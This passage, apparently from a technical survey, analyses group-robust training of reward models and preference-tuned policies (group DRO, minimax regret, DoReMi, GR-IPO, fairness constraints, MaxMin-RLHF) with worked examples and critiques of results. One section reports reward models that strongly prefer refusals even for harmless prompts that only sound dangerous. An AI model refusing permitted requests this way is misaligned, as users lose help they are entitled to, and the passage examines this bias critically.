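Suppose a dataset covers mathematics and creative writing. In every mathematics pair, an annotator picks the better response with probability 0.95. In every creative-writing pair, the probability is only 0.60. The best possible model predicts exactly these probabilities, and its mean loss is the noise floor:

noise floor = −p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p)

The lowest possible loss is 0.20 nats for mathematics and 0.67 for creative writing. A reward model that gives every response the same score has a loss of 0.69 in both domains, so training can lower the loss by at most 0.49 in mathematics and 0.02 in creative writing.

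The worst-group loss can never fall below 0.67, however good the model becomes at mathematics. Any model with a loss of 0.67 on creative writing is optimal for group DRO as long as its mathematics loss is no higher. A model that has learned almost no mathematics can therefore do as well on this objective as one that has learned all of it.

The group weights make this worse during training. Suppose the model has reached the noise floor in creative writing, and its mathematics loss is 0.35. If the two domains have equal weights at that point, the step size is 0.01 and the losses stay constant, creative writing has 25 times the weight of mathematics after 1,000 updates. Mathematics then has only 4% of the weight, although it is the only domain where the model can still improve. If the mathematics loss falls, the gap between the two losses widens and creative writing gains weight even faster.

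At the noise floor, the average gradient for creative writing is zero, so the extra weight only adds noise to the updates. Repeated passes would make the model more likely to memorize arbitrary choices.

Real preference data can be nearly this noisy. On about 320 test pairs, Bai and colleagues found that Anthropic's researchers agreed with the crowdworkers only about 63% of the time, though they suspect the sample was poor. If both groups choose independently and with the same probabilities, this agreement rate implies a noise floor between 0.51 and 0.56 nats, depending on whether the disagreement is spread evenly or concentrated in some of the pairs. Even a perfect model would then improve on random guessing by less than 0.2 nats.

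### Minimizing the worst excess loss

The usual repair is to subtract the loss that no amount of training could remove:

minimize over θ: max over g of [L(g) − L*(g)]

Here L*(g) is the lowest loss that any model of the same kind could reach on group g if it had to fit only that group. The difference between the group's loss and L*(g) is its excess loss, or regret. *Minimax Regret Optimization for Robust Machine Learning under Distribution Shift* (Agarwal and Zhang, 2022) analyses this objective for general sets of distributions. Like Sagawa and colleagues' adjustment for small groups, L*(g) affects training only through the group weights.

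In the example, the losses and excess losses are:

| Stage of training | Mathematics, loss | Creative writing, loss | Mathematics, excess | Creative writing, excess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All responses score the same | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.49 | 0.02 |
| Partly trained | 0.35 | 0.67 | 0.15 | 0.00 |
| Both at the noise floor | 0.20 | 0.67 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Mathematics now has the higher excess from the start. In the partly trained model, 1,000 updates under the same assumptions give mathematics about 4.5 times the weight of creative writing, instead of one twenty-fifth of that weight. The weights stop changing once both domains reach their noise floors.

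Agarwal and Zhang show with a small example that DRO can pick the wrong model. One distribution always produces the value 0.1, and the other produces 0 or 1 with equal probability. The task is to estimate the mean under squared error, and the only available estimates are 0.3 and 0.6. The expected losses on the constant and random distributions are 0.04 and 0.29 for the estimate 0.3, and 0.25 and 0.26 for 0.6. DRO selects 0.6 because its worst loss is 0.26 rather than 0.29, even though 0.25 of each of these two figures is unavoidable noise. The largest regret, measured against the better available estimate for each distribution, is 0.21 for 0.6 and 0.03 for 0.3.

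They also give an example in which regret makes the worse choice. Three models have these losses on two groups:

| Model | Loss on A | Loss on B | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| 3 | Just over 0.5 | 0.4 | Just over 0.5 |

Minimizing regret selects model 2, although model 3 is almost as good on A and far better on B. DRO selects model 3. The problem is that regret on A is measured against model 1, which fits A perfectly and which no balanced model can match. Something similar could happen with small reward models if regret on harmlessness is measured against a specialist that a mixed model can't match. Regret works best when one model can come close to the best possible loss in every domain, as Bai and colleagues' largest models seem able to do.

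Training on regret also requires enough data from each domain. For bounded losses that don't change too steeply, Agarwal and Zhang prove that the learned model's worst regret exceeds the lowest attainable by at most a term of order B/√n. Here n is the number of training examples and B is the largest factor by which any distribution in the ambiguity set upweights an example. B is 100 for a domain with 1% of the data and 10 for a domain with 10%, so the same guarantee for the rarer domain requires 100 times as much total data.

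### What the reference costs

In practice L*(g) is "usually unknown" (*Efficient Algorithms for Empirical Group Distributionally Robust Optimization and Beyond*, 2024). One way to estimate it is to train a separate reward model on each domain and measure its loss on held-out pairs. Together these models train on the whole dataset once, so training them takes about as much compute as the main run, not counting any tuning.

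Errors in the reference affect training whether it is too low or too high. Suppose we measure the creative-writing specialist on pairs it has partly memorized and get a reference of 0.55 instead of 0.67. Creative writing then has an apparent excess of 0.12 that never goes away. At a step size of 0.01, its weight grows 3.3-fold every 1,000 updates relative to a domain with no excess, so the original problem returns in a milder form.

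If the mathematics specialist had too few pairs and only reached a loss of 0.30, the excess for mathematics would drop to zero once the model's loss matched that figure. Training would then stop upweighting mathematics even though its loss could still fall by 0.10. Sampling error matters less than either of these biases, since 1,000 held-out pairs give a standard error of about 0.02 for mathematics and 0.006 for creative writing.

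Xie, Pham and colleagues (2023), in *DoReMi*, reduce the cost by using small models. They choose the mixture of domains for pretraining, the stage in which a language model learns to predict text, in three steps:

1. Train a reference model with 280 million parameters on the default mixture.
2. Train a second model of the same size with group DRO, using its excess loss over the reference model to update the domain weights.
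3. Average the weights over that run, and train a model with 8 billion parameters on data drawn in those proportions.

The two small models took 8% of the computation needed for the large one. On The Pile, a text collection with 22 domains, the new mixture lowered the large model's loss in every domain and raised its average accuracy on five language tasks by 6.5 points.

The reference in DoReMi is the loss that a small model reaches on the default mixture, not an estimate of L*(g), so a domain that this mixture underrepresents gets an easy target. The weights also depend on the size of the model used to find them. A model with 280 million parameters raised the share of Pile-CC, a collection of web pages, from 11% to 61%, but a model with a billion parameters gave OpenWebText the largest increase.

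DoReMi sets negative excess losses to zero for each token before averaging, which would need changing for reward models. Suppose we did this for each preference pair, and a model's loss was 0.2 higher than the reference's on half the creative-writing pairs and 0.2 lower on the rest. The measured excess would be 0.1, even though the model matches the reference on average. Averaging over the domain before setting negative values to zero avoids this.

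In *DRPruning*, Deng, Jiao and colleagues (2024) remove part of a language model's parameters, then continue training to recover its abilities. During training, they fit a curve to each domain's validation loss, predict its final value, and use that as the reference, so they don't need a reference model. Computing the data proportions adds less than 1.5% to training time. They also keep the domain weights within a limited distance of a reference mixture, because they consider plain group DRO so conservative that it ends up training only on the domain with the highest loss.

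In one run, the method raised Wikipedia's share of the data from 4.5% to 18.4%. Wikipedia's loss ended 0.123 lower than with constant proportions, while no other domain's loss changed by more than 0.03. Fitting a similar curve while training a reward model would take little compute, though a single short epoch provides few points. The prediction is also based only on the current run, so if a domain is undertrained, its predicted loss will be high and its actual loss will look acceptable.

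### Reward models with learned or fixed domain weights

DoReMi and DRPruning are minimax methods for language models. Two recent methods that weight domains when training reward models use other objectives.

Cao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *DreamPRM*, train a process reward model, which scores each step of a solution instead of comparing whole responses. The training data are 15 sets of questions with images, on subjects such as science, charts and geometry. The method learns a weight w(g) for each set by solving two nested problems:

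minimize over w: the validation loss of θ(w)

where θ(w) minimizes the sum of w(g)L(g) over the training sets

The validation loss comes from MMMU, a separate collection of university-level questions in 30 subjects. The method does not take a maximum over groups. A training set with noisy labels tends to get a low weight because learning from it doesn't help on MMMU, whereas group DRO would raise its weight because its loss stays high. The weights Cao and colleagues show include 0.55 for a set of easy questions about diagrams and 1.49 for a set that requires more reasoning.

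They used the reward model to choose among eight solutions written by another model. Over five benchmarks, the mean accuracy of the chosen solutions was 54.4% with learned weights and 52.3% with an ordinary process reward model. The learned weights raised accuracy on every benchmark, by 1.5 to 3.2 points, including the one with the lowest accuracy (from 20.6% to 22.1%). These figures measure the accuracy of the chosen solutions, not how accurately the reward model scores each domain. The learned weights also wouldn't protect a domain that MMMU doesn't represent, however badly the model did on it.

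Su, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *RM-OPD*, work with generative reward models, which write a critique of two responses before naming the better one. They first train a specialist for each of mathematics, code and safety, then train one student model to match the specialists' word choices in critiques that the student writes. Critiques of mathematics are long, so mathematics supplied 63.3% of the student's training tokens, code 22.0% and safety 14.8%. RM-OPD multiplies the loss on each token by

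target share of the domain / actual share of the domain

With equal targets, for instance, the multipliers would be 0.53 for mathematics, 1.52 for code and 2.26 for safety. The accuracies over 12 benchmark subsets, in per cent, were:

| Model | Mathematics | Code | Safety | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specialist for each domain | 86.91 | 74.05 | 76.38 | 79.11 |
| Student, no reweighting | 86.11 | 70.42 | 76.13 | 77.55 |
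| Student, reweighted | 86.02 | 73.85 | 78.60 | 79.49 |

Reweighting raised accuracy in the worst domain, code, by 3.4 points and lowered it in mathematics by only 0.1. Mathematics apparently had more influence on training than necessary. The method is close to weighting by inverse group size, with size measured in tokens. It isn't minimax training, because the targets are fixed regardless of the losses. The comparison covers only one base model.

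The domains interfered with each other in Su and colleagues' experiments. Under ordinary mixed training with reinforcement learning, mathematics accuracy on RewardBench fell from 96.4% to 94.0% when they added code to the training data, and to 92.6% when they added safety. They attribute the drops to conflicting gradients. To a first approximation, a step that lowers the loss in one domain raises it in another if their gradients point in opposing directions. Domain weights can change which gradient dominates the step, but they can't remove the conflict.

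Reweighting domains also can't supply knowledge that the preference pairs lack. In *DogeRM*, Lin, Li and colleagues (2024) instead average a reward model's parameters with those of a language model trained on mathematics. This raised accuracy on RewardBench mathematics from 68.2% to 85.2% without any new preference pairs, but accuracy on safety, the reward model's weakest domain, fell slightly from 44.6% to 43.8%.

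### Splitting a domain can change which group is worst

All of these methods take the list of domains as given, but a domain such as "safety" covers both dangerous requests that a model should refuse and harmless ones that only sound dangerous. On one benchmark, Tanwar and Atanasova's harmlessness-only models preferred the right response in 98.7% of pairs where it was a refusal, but in only 5.8% of pairs where it was an answer. On an equal mixture of the two, accuracy would be about 52%, which is close to chance and hides the models' preference for refusals almost regardless of the prompt.

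A made-up dataset shows what this does to the group weights:

| Group | Pairs | Mean loss |
|---|---|---|
| Chat | 4,000 | 0.50 |
| Mathematics | 3,000 | 0.42 |
| Safety, all | 3,000 | 0.40 |
| Safety, should refuse | 2,400 | 0.20 |
| Safety, should answer | 600 | 1.20 |

With three domains, chat is the worst group and safety is the best. If the losses stayed constant for 500 updates at a step size of 0.01, chat would have 44% of the weight and safety would have 27%. A fifth of the safety pairs have prompts that the model should answer, so these pairs would have about 5% of the weight, slightly less than their 6% share of the data.

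After we split safety in two, the pairs whose prompts the model should answer become the worst group by a wide margin. The same 500 updates would give them 95% of the weight. In real training, their loss would fall and their weight would grow more slowly, but the model might still train on those 600 pairs many times.

Splitting domains into smaller groups can never lower a given model's worst-group loss, because a domain's loss is a weighted average of the losses of its parts. The same holds for excess loss. A model that does well on the coarse partition can still do much worse on the finer one.

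This protection requires smaller groups. Going from 4 groups to 32 multiplies the samples needed by about 20 under the tighter of the convergence bounds discussed earlier. Each new group also needs its own reference loss, estimated from fewer pairs. The maximum over many small groups is also more likely to select a group whose loss is high only by chance. The top-k average that Zhang and colleagues propose would help here.

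There is little evidence on how many domains to use. Xie and colleagues found that reweighting had a smaller effect on a dataset with 8 domains than on one with 22, and they suggest the number of domains may be the reason. But the two datasets also differ in content and default mixture.

It seems sensible to split a domain by the right behaviour, such as separating requests to refuse from requests to answer, before splitting it by topic. We can easily test a proposed split by comparing the held-out losses of the two parts. If they differ by no more than sampling error, the split adds a small group and requires us to estimate a reference for it, with little sign that it would protect anyone.

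## Annotators grouped by country and demographic

A prompt usually shows which domain a preference pair belongs to, but rarely who judged it. Two annotators can read the same two responses and choose differently without either making a mistake. A reward model that receives no information about the annotator has to give each response the same score for both of them. Worst-group training can't remove this conflict, and when two groups prefer opposite responses, the resulting model may score both responses equally.

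### Two groups and one score

Suppose a majority group makes up 80% of annotators and chooses response A over response B with probability 0.9. The other 20% choose A with probability 0.2. The reward model predicts a single probability q that an annotator will choose A. A group that chooses A with probability p then has a mean loss of

−p log q − (1 − p) log(1 − q)

Average-loss training sets q to the overall share of choices that favour A, which is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.76. Other objectives give different predictions:

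| Training | q | Majority loss | Minority loss | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average loss | 0.76 | 0.39 | 1.20 | 0.55 |
| Inverse-size weights | 0.55 | 0.62 | 0.76 | 0.65 |
| Group DRO | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.69 |

The minority's loss exceeds the majority's by 0.7 × log(q / (1 − q)), so the worst group is the minority when q is above 0.5 and the majority when q is below 0.5. Moving q towards 0.5 from either side lowers the larger loss, so group DRO stops at 0.5. Group sizes don't matter, so a minority of 1% would produce the same tie as one of 49%.

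At q = 0.5 the reward margin is zero, so the reward model scores the two responses equally and does not rank the minority's preferred response higher. Breaking the tie at random raises worst-group accuracy from 20% to 50% but lowers average accuracy from 76% to 50%.

The outcome is better when the groups feel strongly about different questions. Suppose the majority chooses A with probability 0.9 on one question and 0.7 on another, while the minority chooses A with probability 0.3 and 0.1. Average-loss training gives predictions of 0.78 and 0.58, which favour the majority's choice on both questions. Group DRO gives 0.6 and 0.4, with a loss of 0.67 for each group. The minority then gets its preferred response on the second question, where its preference is stronger than the majority's.

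### A description of the group in the prompt

Ramesh and colleagues avoid the forced compromise by adding group descriptions to the prompt. In the first example, the model can then predict 0.9 for the majority and 0.2 for the minority, and the losses drop to the two groups' noise floors, 0.33 and 0.50. To score a response this way, the system must be given the user's group or infer it from the user's preferences.

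With this information, the best model for each group no longer depends on the other groups. Ramesh and colleagues prove a version of this for policies. If a policy can represent any distribution over responses, maximizing the worst group's penalized reward has the same optimal policy as ordinary training. The worst-group objective therefore matters when capacity, data or training time is so limited that improving the fit for one group worsens it for another.

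### From the reward loss to GR-DPO and GR-IPO

Ramesh and colleagues convert the worst-group Bradley-Terry loss into a loss for a policy instead of using it to train a reward model. They do this with a result from direct preference optimization (DPO), an existing method that trains a policy on preference pairs without a separate reward model.

Let β be the strength of the penalty that reinforcement learning puts on drifting from a reference policy. The best policy π for a reward r then satisfies

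r(x, y) = β log [π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)] + β log Z(x)

where x is the prompt with the group description, y is a response and π_ref is the reference policy. Z(x) depends only on the prompt, so it cancels when we subtract the rejected response's reward from the chosen one's. The margin is then β × h, where

h = log [π(chosen) / π_ref(chosen)] − log [π(rejected) / π_ref(rejected)]

Substituting β × h for the margin in the Bradley-Terry loss and taking the largest group loss gives GR-DPO:

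minimize over π: max over g of the mean of −log σ(β × h) on group g

The policy's log-ratio to the reference, multiplied by β, acts as an implicit reward. Because this reward comes from a policy, its accuracy is only indirect evidence about a separate reward model. The implicit reward can also rank a pair correctly while the policy still gives the rejected response a higher probability. This happens, for example, if training moves the chosen response's probability from 0.20 to 0.35 and the rejected one's from 0.60 to 0.45.

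A weakness of DPO is that a dataset usually records only one judgement per pair. Taken literally, this means that the chosen response always wins, and the loss keeps falling as h grows without limit. Identity preference optimization (IPO) replaces the logistic loss with a squared loss that has a finite target:

loss = (h − 1 / (2β))²

GR-IPO takes the maximum of this loss over groups. With β = 0.1, the target for h is 5, and a larger h raises the loss. But the squared loss doesn't resolve disagreement between groups. In the first example without group information, GR-IPO also ends at h = 0.

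Both methods use group DRO's adaptive group weights. In GR-DPO, the size of each pair's update is proportional to the group's weight times σ(−β × h), so the weights again have little effect on pairs that the policy already ranks correctly by a wide margin.

Drawing groups in proportion to their size avoids repeating the small ones, but Ramesh and colleagues' convergence bound grows with the square root of N / N_min, where N is the number of pairs and N_min is the size of the smallest group. With five equal groups, this ratio is 5. If the smallest group has 1% of the data, the ratio is 100, and the bound is about 4.5 times as large for the same number of updates. Like the earlier bounds, this one assumes a convex loss.

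### Trading worst-case against average loss

Ramesh and colleagues also propose an objective between the two extremes:

(1 − χ) × weighted average of the group losses + χ × largest group loss

Setting the parameter χ to 0 gives ordinary training on the weighted average, and setting it to 1 gives group DRO. The training algorithm hardly changes, because the combined weight of group g is

(1 − χ) × μ(g) + χ × α(g)

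where μ(g) is its fixed weight in the average and α(g) is its adaptive weight. With five groups, equal fixed weights and χ = 0.5, every group keeps a weight between 0.1 and 0.6. No group can drop out of training, and none can take it over.

The effect of χ can be far from proportional. In the example with one score for two groups, if the fixed weights equal the population shares, the prediction is q = 0.76 − 0.56χ until it reaches a tie at 0.5, when χ = 0.46, and it stays there for all higher values up to 1. At χ = 0.25, q is 0.62, and the losses are 0.53 for the majority and 0.87 for the minority. Ramesh and colleagues leave the tuning of χ to future work.

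### Unequal sizes and unequal difficulty

Ramesh and colleagues first tested their methods on synthetic data with two groups, 300 preference pairs and 20 random seeds. Each pair compared two actions in a randomly chosen state. The reward was a linear function of four features, and the policy had one parameter per feature. They measured the highest validation loss and the highest reward error of any group. Reward error is the true reward a group loses when it receives the action that the trained model ranks first.

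The comparisons included ordinary DPO and IPO, as well as versions that weight each pair by the inverse of its group's size. There were three main settings:

- **Unequal sizes.** The groups had 20% and 80% of the data and were equally hard to learn. Worst-group training did best, but inverse-size weights came close. In a variant with different features, GR-IPO exactly matched inverse-size weighting.
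- **Unequal difficulty.** The groups had the same size, but one compared actions whose rewards were further apart, which made its preferences easier to learn. Inverse-size weights had no effect here, and worst-group training lowered both the highest loss and the highest reward error.
- **Both.** Worst-group training had a clear advantage over ordinary training and inverse-size weights.

This pattern fits the earlier argument about fixed weights. Ramesh and colleagues acknowledge that their approach offers no significant advantage when groups have similar sizes and difficulty.

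In the main variant with different features, the two groups have the same true reward function, but their features appear in a different order, so no single set of parameters fits both. In another variant, the groups have the same features but different reward functions, so the policy can't distinguish them, which is the situation without group information. In that variant, when the groups were unequally difficult, GR-IPO had a lower worst-group validation loss than ordinary IPO but a higher worst-group reward error, which Ramesh and colleagues attribute to overfitting. A lower worst-group loss therefore doesn't guarantee better responses for the worst-off group. GR-DPO still had the lowest worst-group reward error of all the methods.

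### Survey answers from five countries

The experiment on real data used GlobalOpinionQA, which contains 2,554 survey questions on topics such as politics, religion and technology, and the share of respondents in each country who chose each answer. Ramesh and colleagues selected 572 examples from Nigeria, 570 from Egypt, 376 from India, 309 from China and 712 from Japan, and used 80% for training, 10% for validation and 10% for testing. The prompt named the country and listed the possible answers, and the response was a single letter.

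They first fine-tuned Gemma-2B, a language model with about two billion parameters, to give each country's most common answer, then trained it further with IPO or GR-IPO. In each pair, the chosen response was the country's most common answer and the rejected response was another answer picked at random.

Over five seeds, GR-IPO had a lower worst-group test loss than IPO and a higher worst-group accuracy for the implicit reward. It also narrowed the gap between the best and worst groups. The model did worse on two of the five groups even before preference training, and GR-IPO gave those groups more weight. Ramesh and colleagues conclude that the original language model was inherently worse at judging answers for those two groups.

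The choice of labels makes this task easier than learning from individual annotators. Suppose 40% of a country's respondents chose the first answer, 35% the second and 25% the third. For that country, the first answer always beats both of the others. If the labels came from individual respondents instead, the first answer would beat the second only 53% of the time, and the loss on those pairs could never fall below 0.69. With this disagreement removed, a high loss reflects something the model hasn't learned. But this leaves out everyone who disagrees with their country's most common answer, so the experiment protects countries but not the minorities within them.

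The comparison has other weaknesses. It lacks a version with inverse-size weights, so we can't tell how much of the gain comes from adaptive weighting. Ordinary IPO and GR-IPO also used different learning rates. IPO training lowered its rate when the average group loss on validation data stopped improving, while GR-IPO training lowered its rate when the worst-group validation loss stopped improving. The test sets are also small, with about 31 examples for China and 71 for Japan, so at 80% accuracy the standard errors would be about 7 and 5 points. Repeating the training with new seeds doesn't reduce this error if the test examples stay the same.

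The group weights used a step size of 0.0000005, which is small but could still shift the weights because the losses were large. At β = 0.01 the target for h was 50, so a policy identical to its reference would have a squared loss of 2,500 per pair. A constant gap of 500 between two groups' losses would produce a tenfold ratio between their weights after about 9,200 updates. Training was long enough for such changes, since the learning rate fell only after 4,000 iterations without improvement. Even at one example per iteration, 4,000 iterations would be about two passes through the roughly 2,030 training examples, so the result doesn't show how GR-IPO would perform in a single epoch.

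### Equal probabilities instead of the lowest maximum

Another approach to demographic groups is to require similar results for all of them. Choi, Subramaniam and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness Aware Reward Optimization*, add such requirements to the training of reward models. Their starting quantity is σ(m), the probability that the model gives to the annotator's actual choice. They consider three requirements, each with a tolerance:

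- **Demographic parity** limits the difference between groups in the mean of σ(m).
- **Equalized odds** applies the limit separately to pairs that the model ranks correctly and pairs that it ranks wrongly.
- **Counterfactual fairness** applies it within each level of another attribute, such as age, that may legitimately affect the answer. Despite the name, the definition compares observed groups and does not involve counterfactual cases.

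The training problem is

minimize over the model, maximize over λ ≥ 0: average loss + sum of λ × constraint violation

where each λ is a penalty that grows while its constraint is violated. This resembles the game in group DRO, but the penalties multiply differences between groups instead of the groups' losses. To limit the number of constraints, Choi and colleagues compare every group with one reference group. Nine groups then need eight comparisons instead of 36. If each group is within 0.05 of the reference, any two groups are within 0.10 of each other.

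Lowering the better-off group's probability closes a gap just as well as raising the worse-off group's. Consider another pair without group information, on which 80% of annotators choose A with probability 0.9 and the other 20% choose it with probability 0.6. Both groups prefer A, but the second is less decided:

| Training | q | Loss, more decided group | Loss, less decided group |
|---|---|---|---|
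| Average loss | 0.84 | 0.34 | 0.84 |
| Group DRO | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.67 |
| Exact demographic parity | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.69 |

The model gives the annotators' choices a mean probability of 0.1 + 0.8q in the first group and 0.4 + 0.2q in the second. These are equal only at q = 0.5. Exact parity therefore requires the model to give the two responses equal probability even though both groups rank them the same way, and both groups have a higher loss than under group DRO. A tolerance of 0.05 would allow q to rise to 0.58. In a real dataset the constraint applies to the mean over many pairs, so the distortion on any one pair may be much smaller.

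Equal mean probabilities also don't imply equal accuracy. If every pair in one group has a margin of 0.1, the mean probability is 0.525 and accuracy is 100%. A second group with margins of 5 on 52.5% of its pairs and −5 on the rest has the same mean probability but an accuracy of 52.5%. Choi and colleagues state that their differentiable constraint is an upper bound on the true violation, but this example shows that the bound doesn't always hold if the true violation is a difference in accuracy.

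### Results and accuracy cost of the constraints

Choi and colleagues first applied the constraints to a classifier that predicts employment from US census records. The demographic-parity gap fell from 0.037 for the baseline to 0.007. Accuracy was 88.9% (standard deviation 1.3 points), compared with 87.7% (1.9 points) for the baseline, so there was no sign that the constraints reduced accuracy. However, the task does not involve preference pairs.

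They then trained reward models on PRISM, a set of preference pairs with demographic information about the annotators. They tested these models on BBQ, a set of multiple-choice questions about social stereotypes. Ambiguous questions don't contain enough information for an answer, so the right choice is to say that the answer is unknown. The results with demographic parity were:

| Language model | Ambiguous accuracy, original | With parity | Ambiguous bias, original | With parity | Unambiguous accuracy, original | With parity |
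|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 63.91 | 63.20 | 14.73 | 6.81 | 83.20 | 83.93 |
| Phi-3-Mini | 42.14 | 46.55 | 11.91 | 9.15 | 71.92 | 71.99 |
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | 58.97 | 59.18 | 11.44 | 9.11 | 74.14 | 75.11 |

Bias on ambiguous questions fell for every combination of the three models and three constraints. Changes in accuracy ranged from a loss of 1.9 points to a gain of 4.4 points. When Choi and colleagues used the reward models to choose the least toxic of ten responses, toxicity was also lower than with the original models, and the drop was largest for Gemma with equalized odds.

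These comparisons can't isolate the effect of the constraints, because the baseline is the original language model rather than a reward model trained on PRISM without the constraints. Ordinary training on PRISM might have reduced bias too, or raised accuracy by more. The BBQ and toxicity scores also don't measure how well each demographic group's preferences are learned, so they can't show whether the constraints raised the worst group's accuracy or lowered everyone else's.

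Choi and colleagues also derive a bound on how unfair a policy can become during reinforcement learning. The policy's fairness violation is at most that of the reference policy plus √(2 × KL), where KL is the divergence between the two policies in nats. The added term is 0.2 at a divergence of 0.02 and reaches 1, the largest possible gap between two probabilities, at a divergence of 0.5. The bound is therefore informative only when the policy stays very close to its reference.

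### Shifts within groups

Group DRO and the fairness constraints both treat each group's data as representative of the group. But the Egyptian annotators on one project may ask different questions from those on the next, or disagree with them about the answers. Jian and Yang (2026), in *TPO*, train a policy with DPO and an ambiguity set that allows changes at three levels:

1. The group proportions can move away from those in the training data by a limited total amount.
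2. The prompts within a group can change, which the method imitates by shifting their numerical representations (embeddings) a short distance in the direction that raises the loss.
3. The label of any pair can flip with a probability of at most ρ.

In the worst case, label flips add ρ × m to the loss of a pair with a positive margin m, and nothing to the loss of a pair with a negative margin. The margin that minimizes the loss for a single pair is then log((1 − ρ) / ρ), which is 4.6 for ρ = 0.01 and 2.2 for ρ = 0.1. A higher risk of flipped labels therefore makes the policy less confident.

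The experiments involved no human annotators. Jian and Yang generated completions for the openings of short social-media texts and scored them with a mixture of an anger reward and a fear reward. They defined six groups by clustering the prompts and responses. The test sets changed the group proportions, replaced words in the prompts with synonyms, shifted the reward from fear towards anger, or did all three. Averaged over these four test sets, the accuracies for Qwen2.5-0.5B, in per cent, were:

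| Training | Average accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 82.6 | 76.9 |
| Group shifts only | 82.7 | 77.6 |
| Label flips only | 83.4 | 78.5 |
| Prompt shifts only | 84.2 | 81.0 |
| All three (TPO) | 85.2 | 81.6 |

Most of the improvement comes from the prompt shifts. Group weights alone raised worst-group accuracy by only 0.7 points, which could easily be chance, since the standard deviations over three seeds are often 1 to 2 points on a single test set. On three other models, TPO improved worst-group accuracy over DPO by 0.5 to 4.7 points and average accuracy by 1.1 to 5.2 points.

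Jian and Yang treat the version with group shifts alone as equivalent to Ramesh and colleagues' method, but it appears to be more restricted. The largest limit in their search allowed 20% of the total weight to move between groups. The groups made up between 3% and 40% of the training data, and matching the test set's equal proportions would require moving about 32%. Full group DRO would allow a shift that large, so the small gain from group weights here isn't strong evidence against full group DRO.

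The extra protection also doesn't remove the need for data from every group. For a simplified policy, Jian and Yang prove a bound on parameter error that is inversely proportional to the fourth root of the smallest group's size, ignoring logarithmic factors. Halving the bound would take about 16 times as many examples from that group.

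## Groups inferred from the preferences themselves

Preference datasets often record which annotator made each comparison but not the annotator's country, age or politics. Even when this information is available, people from the same country may want different things. Several methods therefore group annotators by how similar their choices are. Training can then protect those groups, but any errors in the grouping carry over into the training objective.

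### The cost of a single reward function

Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, prove that a single reward function must misrepresent a group with distinctive preferences. They measure the difference between two groups by the total variation distance between their preference distributions. For a single pair, this is the gap between the groups' probabilities of choosing response A. Average-loss training fits the mixture of all groups, and its parameters φ differ from the parameters φ(u) that fit group u:

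‖φ − φ(u)‖ ≥ ε × (1 − η(u)) / (4D)

Here η(u) is group u's share of the population, and D is the largest possible length of a response's feature vector. With two groups, ε is the distance between them. With more than two, ε is how much further group u is from some reference group than any other group is.

In the earlier example, 80% of annotators choose A with probability 0.9 and the other 20% with probability 0.2, so ε is 0.7. With D = 1, the bound is 0.14 for the minority and 0.035 for the majority. The bound is loose, since matching the minority would require moving the margin from 1.15 to −1.39, which takes a parameter change of at least 1.27.

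The proof assumes unlimited data, a reward that is linear in fixed features, and a single reward function that reproduces the mixed preferences exactly. The last assumption is doubtful, because a mixture of Bradley-Terry models is generally not a Bradley-Terry model. A second theorem gives a lower bound, proportional to ε × (1 − η(u)), on how far the policy trained on the single reward falls short of the group's best policy. The proof derives this bound from the square of the parameter distance, so the term should apparently be squared too. Squaring lowers it from 0.56 to 0.31 for the minority in the example. The result also doesn't cover reward models that receive a description of the annotator's group.

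Chakraborty and colleagues then measured the loss of accuracy. GPT-4 played the annotators, with one group preferring answers that an elementary-school pupil could follow and the other preferring answers that only a PhD student in the field could. A single reward model based on Tulu2-7B, a language model with seven billion parameters, had these accuracies, in per cent:

| Majority to minority | Majority | Minority | Mean of the two groups | Average at the training ratio |
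|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1:1 | 66.8 | 70.4 | 68.6 | 68.6 |
| 2:1 | 72.8 | 48.8 | 60.8 | 64.8 |
| 6:1 | 72.4 | 45.2 | 58.8 | 68.5 |
| 10:1 | 71.6 | 42.0 | 56.8 | 68.9 |

The last column is calculated from the group accuracies. If the test data had the same mix as the training data, average accuracy would be almost the same at 1:1 and 10:1, even though minority accuracy falls by 28 points, with most of the drop occurring by 2:1. Every group accuracy is a multiple of 0.4%, which suggests 250 test pairs per group and a standard error of about 3 points.

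### What repeated judgments reveal

Whether hidden groups can be identified depends on how many judgments each annotator makes. If every annotator in the example judges one pair, 76% choose A. A population in which everyone chooses A with probability 0.76 would produce the same data, so no algorithm could tell the two populations apart.

Two comparable judgments per annotator distinguish the mixture from the uniform population. An annotator prefers A both times with probability 0.8 × 0.9² + 0.2 × 0.2² = 65.6% in the mixture and 0.76² = 57.8% in the uniform population. The mixture produces a correlation of 0.43 between an annotator's two judgments, which is about three standard errors from zero with 50 annotators.

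It takes much more data to learn what the groups are, including their sizes, than to learn that they exist. A population in which 70% of people choose A with probability 0.943 and 30% with probability 0.332 also favours A in 76% of single judgments, and two judgments from the same person both favour A 65.6% of the time, as before. Three judgments per person would barely distinguish this population from the original, because all three favour A 59.9% of the time instead of 58.5%.

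Real annotators rarely judge the same pair repeatedly, so a model has to infer which judgments are comparable. For instance, it can treat a person's choice of the shorter answer to one prompt as evidence about their choices on other prompts. *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning* (Poddar, Wan and colleagues, 2024) describes an encoder trained to do this. The encoder takes several comparisons by one annotator and outputs a probability distribution over a hidden user type, which the reward model receives as an extra input. The method needs no demographic data, but the comparisons must be grouped by annotator.

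Without that link, even unlimited data may not be enough to infer the groups. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (Kim, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) defines groups by the response their members rank first, and shows that different populations can have the same preference rates on every pair of responses. Suppose half of one population ranks three responses a, b, c and the other half ranks them c, b, a. In a second population, half rank them b, a, c and half c, a, b. Each response beats each other one half the time in both populations, but only the second has a group that ranks b first.

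Kim and colleagues therefore estimate a set of possible group shares that fit the data, rather than a single answer. Here, no response can be the first choice of more than half the population, because everyone who ranks a response first also prefers it in every pair that includes it.

### Sorting annotators and refitting the models

Chakraborty and colleagues find groups with expectation-maximization, a standard procedure for fitting mixtures. Their version gives each annotator to exactly one group:

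1. Start with a chosen number of reward models, one per group.
2. For each annotator, multiply together the probabilities that a model gives to all of that annotator's choices. Assign the annotator to the model with the highest product.
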